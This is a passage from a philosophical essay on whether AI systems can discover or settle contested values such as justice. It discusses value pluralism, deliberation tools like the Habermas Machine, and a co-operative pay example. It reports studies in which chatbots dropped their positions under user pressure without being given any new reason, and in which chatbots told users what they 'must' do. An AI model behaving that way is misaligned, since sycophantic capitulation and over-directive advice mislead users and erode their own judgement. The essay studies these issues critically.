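Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, examines a reason to hope that better models will discover the right answers about justice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that true statements are connected in a "web of truth" into which lies do not fit. If so, a model could use the truths it has learned to fill gaps in its training data and correct mistakes.

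Queloz uses a noughts-and-crosses grid to illustrate how this could work. If we know that the grid contains exactly one cross, and that it is in the middle row but not in the right-hand square of that row, we can work out that it is not in the right-hand column. Truths about geography, for instance, are connected in the same way. They are consistent, because none contradicts another, and coherent, because some give us reasons to accept others.

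Queloz doubts that truths about value are like this. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, some of which conflict by their nature, and that no common unit or general rule settles every conflict. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one must be wrong. But if honesty requires us to tell a friend something and kindness requires us not to, we may have made no mistake. We have to judge which matters more this time, and we may reasonably regret what we give up.

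A model that treats every conflict as an error will therefore misrepresent our values. For this reason, Queloz criticises a system built by Feng and colleagues, which filters the moral requirements it extracts from a model to make them consistent. In Ana and Ben's case, such a filter might delete one of their principles, although both are good reasons for a division. It would treat a contest of the kind Gallie describes as a defect of the kind Scharp describes.

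Queloz sometimes overstates the point by saying that truths about value may be inconsistent. "Ana's extra work is a reason to pay her more" and "Ben's equal need is a reason to pay him the same" do not contradict each other, because either reason can be outweighed. His argument requires only that we cannot work out how much weight each reason has in this case from the two reasons and everything else we know about value. If pluralists are right about that, a model cannot infer the weights either.

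A model may still learn a great deal from examples. Queloz cites an experiment in which people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. This suggests that a model can give advice people value without a complete system of moral truths, though it doesn't show that the advice was correct. Queloz also accepts that developers may find other ways to go beyond the training data.

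### Whose judgement of importance?

Queloz also argues that some judgements belong to the person who has to act. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting, and an AI system has listed every relevant consideration. They still have to decide which considerations matter most to them, and may learn something about themselves by deciding. Even someone who resolved always to follow the system's advice would have to decide when and how to follow it.

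This shows that nobody can delegate every decision, but a person may be left with very little to decide. Someone who lets a chatbot choose her career and decides only when to resign has delegated nearly everything that matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, describes users who repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its standards without any independent moral reasoning.

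Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues against training an adviser on each user's own values, partly because the decisions it would advise on are personal. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains her worry that such an adviser would extrapolate too cautiously from a person's existing commitments and leave less room for moral development. She prefers a general adviser that exposes people to competing views.

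Carla's change of mind about democracy shows the danger. An adviser trained on her earlier opinions, which put elections first, might have told her that Ashby was clearly the more democratic town. She would then have had less reason to think about the open meeting in Barton that saved the bus route.

Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, accepts and develops this argument against personalised advisers, but adds that general advisers are limited too, because truths about value don't form a system. A general adviser could tell Carla about both towns and explain why people value elections and participation. To rank the two values as well, it would need a ranking that suited everyone who asked, and on the pluralist view there may not be one.

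### The Habermas Machine

Some AI systems help people write a shared answer instead of giving them one. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported experiments with the Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes statements meant to express the common ground in a small group.

Each member first writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. The members see the leading drafts, rank them and write criticisms of the winner. The system then revises the statement, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

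Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators, who took several minutes to do what the machine did in seconds. They approved of the revised statements more than the first versions, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. The researchers obtained similar results with a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom. By removing parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high level of endorsement.

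For a contested concept, however, endorsement may not show agreement, because people can support the same vague statement while interpreting it differently. Ana and Ben might both approve the statement "Pay should fairly reflect people's work and their needs" and still be 30 coins apart, because it does not say how much work and need should count. To find out whether this had happened, researchers could ask the participants to apply the statement to several cases and see whether they agreed more than before.

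Hohnen-Ford and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim for convergence at all when people disagree deeply about issues such as abortion. Several coherent moral outlooks can support opposing positions, so they consider it unrealistic, and often inappropriate, to expect people to converge on a middle position. They mainly criticise chatbots whose success is measured by whether users move towards the midpoint of an opinion scale. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the chatbot.

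They do not accuse the Habermas Machine of this mistake, because it searches for statements that a group can endorse and takes minority criticisms into account. But they think the most important aim in such disagreements is to help people understand an opposing view and their own, and that the Habermas Machine has a different aim. It seems well suited to producing an agreed text, which a group that has to act may need, but a group that only wants to understand what divides it may learn more from a clear account of the disagreement.

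### Models that keep disagreement visible

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have designed a prototype called CONSIDER for the second purpose. It presents one user with a serious opposing view. They rely on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opponent may be right or partly right, or may at least help us understand our own view better. None of these benefits requires anyone to change sides. Gallie hoped for something similar from people who recognised that their dispute would not end.

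An AI system can settle the meaning of a contested term only if it doesn't give way whenever a user objects. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) studied how models respond when a user makes a debatable claim, gets a reply, and then insists or complains without offering a new reason. They gave 198 such exchanges to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them to GPT-4o. Claude moved towards the user's view 73% of the time and GPT-4o 81%.

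The researchers also scored each second reply from 0 to 1. A reply got 0 unless it acknowledged the limits of the view it expressed and named the conflict with other views or the evidence. A reply that did both got 1 if the model kept its position and explained why well, or changed it because of a new reason, and less if the model gave way to pressure. Claude averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o averaged 0.14. Both models did best when the evidence could settle the question, and worst on personal and professional matters.

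These figures call for some caution. The user's first claim was broadly correct in a third of the prompts, so moving towards the user was not always a mistake. Scorers also had to count unclear cases as giving way, which may have made the models look worse. Developers have since replaced both models with much newer ones. Still, the study identifies a weakness that listing several viewpoints would not fix, because a model could tell Ana that need matters and then drop the point as soon as she complained.

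### Courts apply contested concepts every day

*Metis AI* (Li 2026) gives a more general reason to keep AI systems away from contested concepts. Li writes that AI requires "operationalized definitions", definitions precise enough to apply mechanically, and that essentially contested concepts "resist operationalization by their nature".

People can turn a contested concept into a workable rule. Courts regularly decide whether someone received a fair hearing. The rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States are an even clearer example. In the early 2000s, people worried that the existing system treated older patients unfairly and neglected differences in medical urgency. After several rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, although people can still disagree about what a fair allocation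 is.

Language models also probably do not need precise definitions. They learn how people use the word "fair" from a vast number of examples and can apply it to a new case without a formula, though they, like people, may apply it badly.

A weaker version of Li's claim is more plausible, namely that no precise rule captures everything competent speakers reasonably mean by "fair". This is equally true of rules written by judges or officials. Courts deal with it partly by limiting what they decide. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, some judges rule narrowly on the case before them and avoid general theories, and courts can decline to decide a question too early. A court can therefore decide that a particular hearing was unfair without settling what fairness is.

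Li also emphasises responsibility. A diagnosis that a doctor signs is a different social act from the same diagnosis produced by an algorithm, because the doctor answers for it. Responsibility is a better reason for caution than the difficulty of defining contested terms. It does not rule out using AI, since a judge who consults a model still has to sign the decision and defend the reasoning.

An organisation can also use a model to find cases that need human review. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal by Dave Wilner for moderating online content. The model checks each post against several wordings of the same policy. If the results differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy, because the disagreement may show that the policy is unclear.

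### An AI told to promote justice

Suppose Ana and Ben's co-operative asks an AI system to divide the money from each job and tells it to promote justice. The system starts with their 100 coins. Ana still wants 80 for herself, and Ben wants them to get 50 each.

The system first has to find out what the dispute covers. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, compare six conceptions of justice by asking who is owed something, what they are owed, and on what basis. The answers can change the whole design of a system. For example, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka imagine replacing the COMPAS risk score, which courts use to predict reoffending. On a free-market conception, the new system would put a price on liberty, much as American bail does. On a socialist conception, it would start from needs that detention interrupts,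 such as keeping a job and a home. In the co-operative, someone might likewise ask whether sick members should share the money, or whether Ana is owed a day off as well as coins.

The system should also check whether the members' principles contradict each other, using tests such as whether either principle can be outweighed. Ana and Ben both accept that work and need each deserve some weight, so the system has found a contest, with no contradiction to repair. It still has to pay them, and it can proceed in at least three ways.

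The system could stop using the word "justice" and adopt successor concepts, reporting Ana's earned share of 80 coins and her needs share of 50. This would make the disagreement easy to see. But if the system interprets "promote justice" as "pay earned shares", it is settling the dispute over what justice means, not just adding technical terms. It would then treat Ben's objection as a request for something other than justice.

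An AI system could spread weight over the rival conceptions. If contribution gives Ana 80 coins and need gives her 50, equal weights give her 65. Both claims affect the result, which is attractive when the parties can divide what they are arguing about. But suppose a programmer lists equality as a third conception, which also gives Ana 50. With equal weights, her payment falls to (80 + 50 + 50) ÷ 3, or 60 coins. She loses 5 coins because of how the programmer wrote the list, although no member has changed their mind.

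Averaging also fails when the members can't divide something, such as a single training place each month. Suppose the system gives contribution 60% of the weight and need 40%. If it always follows the conception with more weight, it will never award the place by need. If it chooses between them by lottery each month, it will award the place by need about five times a year, but two members with identical claims may get different results in different months.

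Researchers who want AI systems to reflect many values face a related choice. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe three approaches that Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024. A model can cover the range of reasonable views, follow whichever set of values someone selects, or give answers in proportion to the views in a population. The third approach might suit a chatbot that helps people explore opinions, but it would be a poor way to set wages, because someone's pay could depend on which opinion the system expressed that day.

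Finally, the system could act on a stated working criterion that members can challenge. Suppose a members' meeting decides that everyone on a job gets at least 20 coins and that hours worked determine the rest. Ana then gets 68 coins and Ben gets 32. The system would tell Ben that it applied this rule, without claiming that justice means paying him 32 coins. It would also tell him that he would have received 18 more coins if payment had depended only on need, and that he can ask a panel of members to change the payment or the rule.

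This approach lets the co-operative act without treating Ben's conception as a mistake. It also gives him the acknowledgement that Williams thought losers need. But whoever writes the first criterion has an advantage, and members with little time may never challenge it. A right to object also achieves little if nobody has to answer the objection, so the panel would need the power to reverse decisions, a deadline for replying, and a duty to publish its reasons. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz similarly argues that the public must be able to contest the norms that personalised advisers apply.

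A challengeable criterion is the best of the three for decisions that bind a group, and it can use the other two. The system can explain its payments in terms of earned shares and needs shares, and the members can adopt equal weights as their criterion. They would then have chosen the weights themselves and could change them.

### When an AI should settle the matter

There is still a good case for letting an AI system settle some contests over meaning. Delay can be harmful. The reform of kidney allocation took 20 years, and patients needed kidneys throughout. Leaving a word's meaning open can also help powerful people. A manager who never says what "qualified" means can favour friends, but if the criterion is published, rejected applicants can at least check the decision against it.

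In some disputes, getting an answer matters much more than which answer it is. In an American insurance case, a judge asked ChatGPT whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. The landscaper who had installed it and the insurer needed to know who would pay, and few people would lose much if a court settled the meaning of "landscaping" for such policies. Supporters of using models this way argue that they are cheaper and more consistent than judges with dictionaries, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the answer about trampolines changed with the wording of the question.

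People may also agree to accept an AI system's decision, as they might an arbitrator's. If Ana and Ben are tired of arguing and only 100 coins are at stake, they can let the system choose a division and return to the argument after the next job. The case for deferring to the system is strongest when the stakes are low, the decision can be reversed, and the people it affects have agreed to the procedure. It is much weaker for "liberty" in a constitution or "democracy" in an election law, where people may need the disputed word to criticise whoever made the decision.

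When many organisations use the same AI system to settle a contested term, one reading can displace the others even if each decision is reasonable. Among 1,000 co-operatives whose managers decide how to divide pay, for example, 600 managers might put contribution first and 400 might put need first. If all 1,000 co-operatives replace their managers with the same AI system, and it slightly favours contribution, the split can become 1,000 to none. Workers who think need should come first can then no longer find a co-operative that divides pay that way.

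It is unclear how uniform AI systems are in practice. Besides the disagreements that He and colleagues found, *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen in which models seldom agreed about everyday moral dilemmas. But variety between models helps little if each person consults only one, or if every co-operative buys the same one.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users creates the opposite danger. If a chatbot tells Ana that justice means reward for work and tells Ben that it means provision for need, both conceptions survive, but neither person hears a good argument for the other's view. They may arrive at the next meeting more confident and less able to understand each other. Developers who try to avoid uniformity by adapting a model to each user could make this problem worse.

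Uniformity would also make it harder to discover whether a conception works well. When some co-operatives pay by contribution and others by need, people can compare how long workers stay, how they treat sick colleagues and how well they do the job. If one AI system divided pay everywhere by the same rule, nobody could make this comparison. Gallie's defence of contested concepts depends on the idea that rivalry between conceptions can improve what everyone values.
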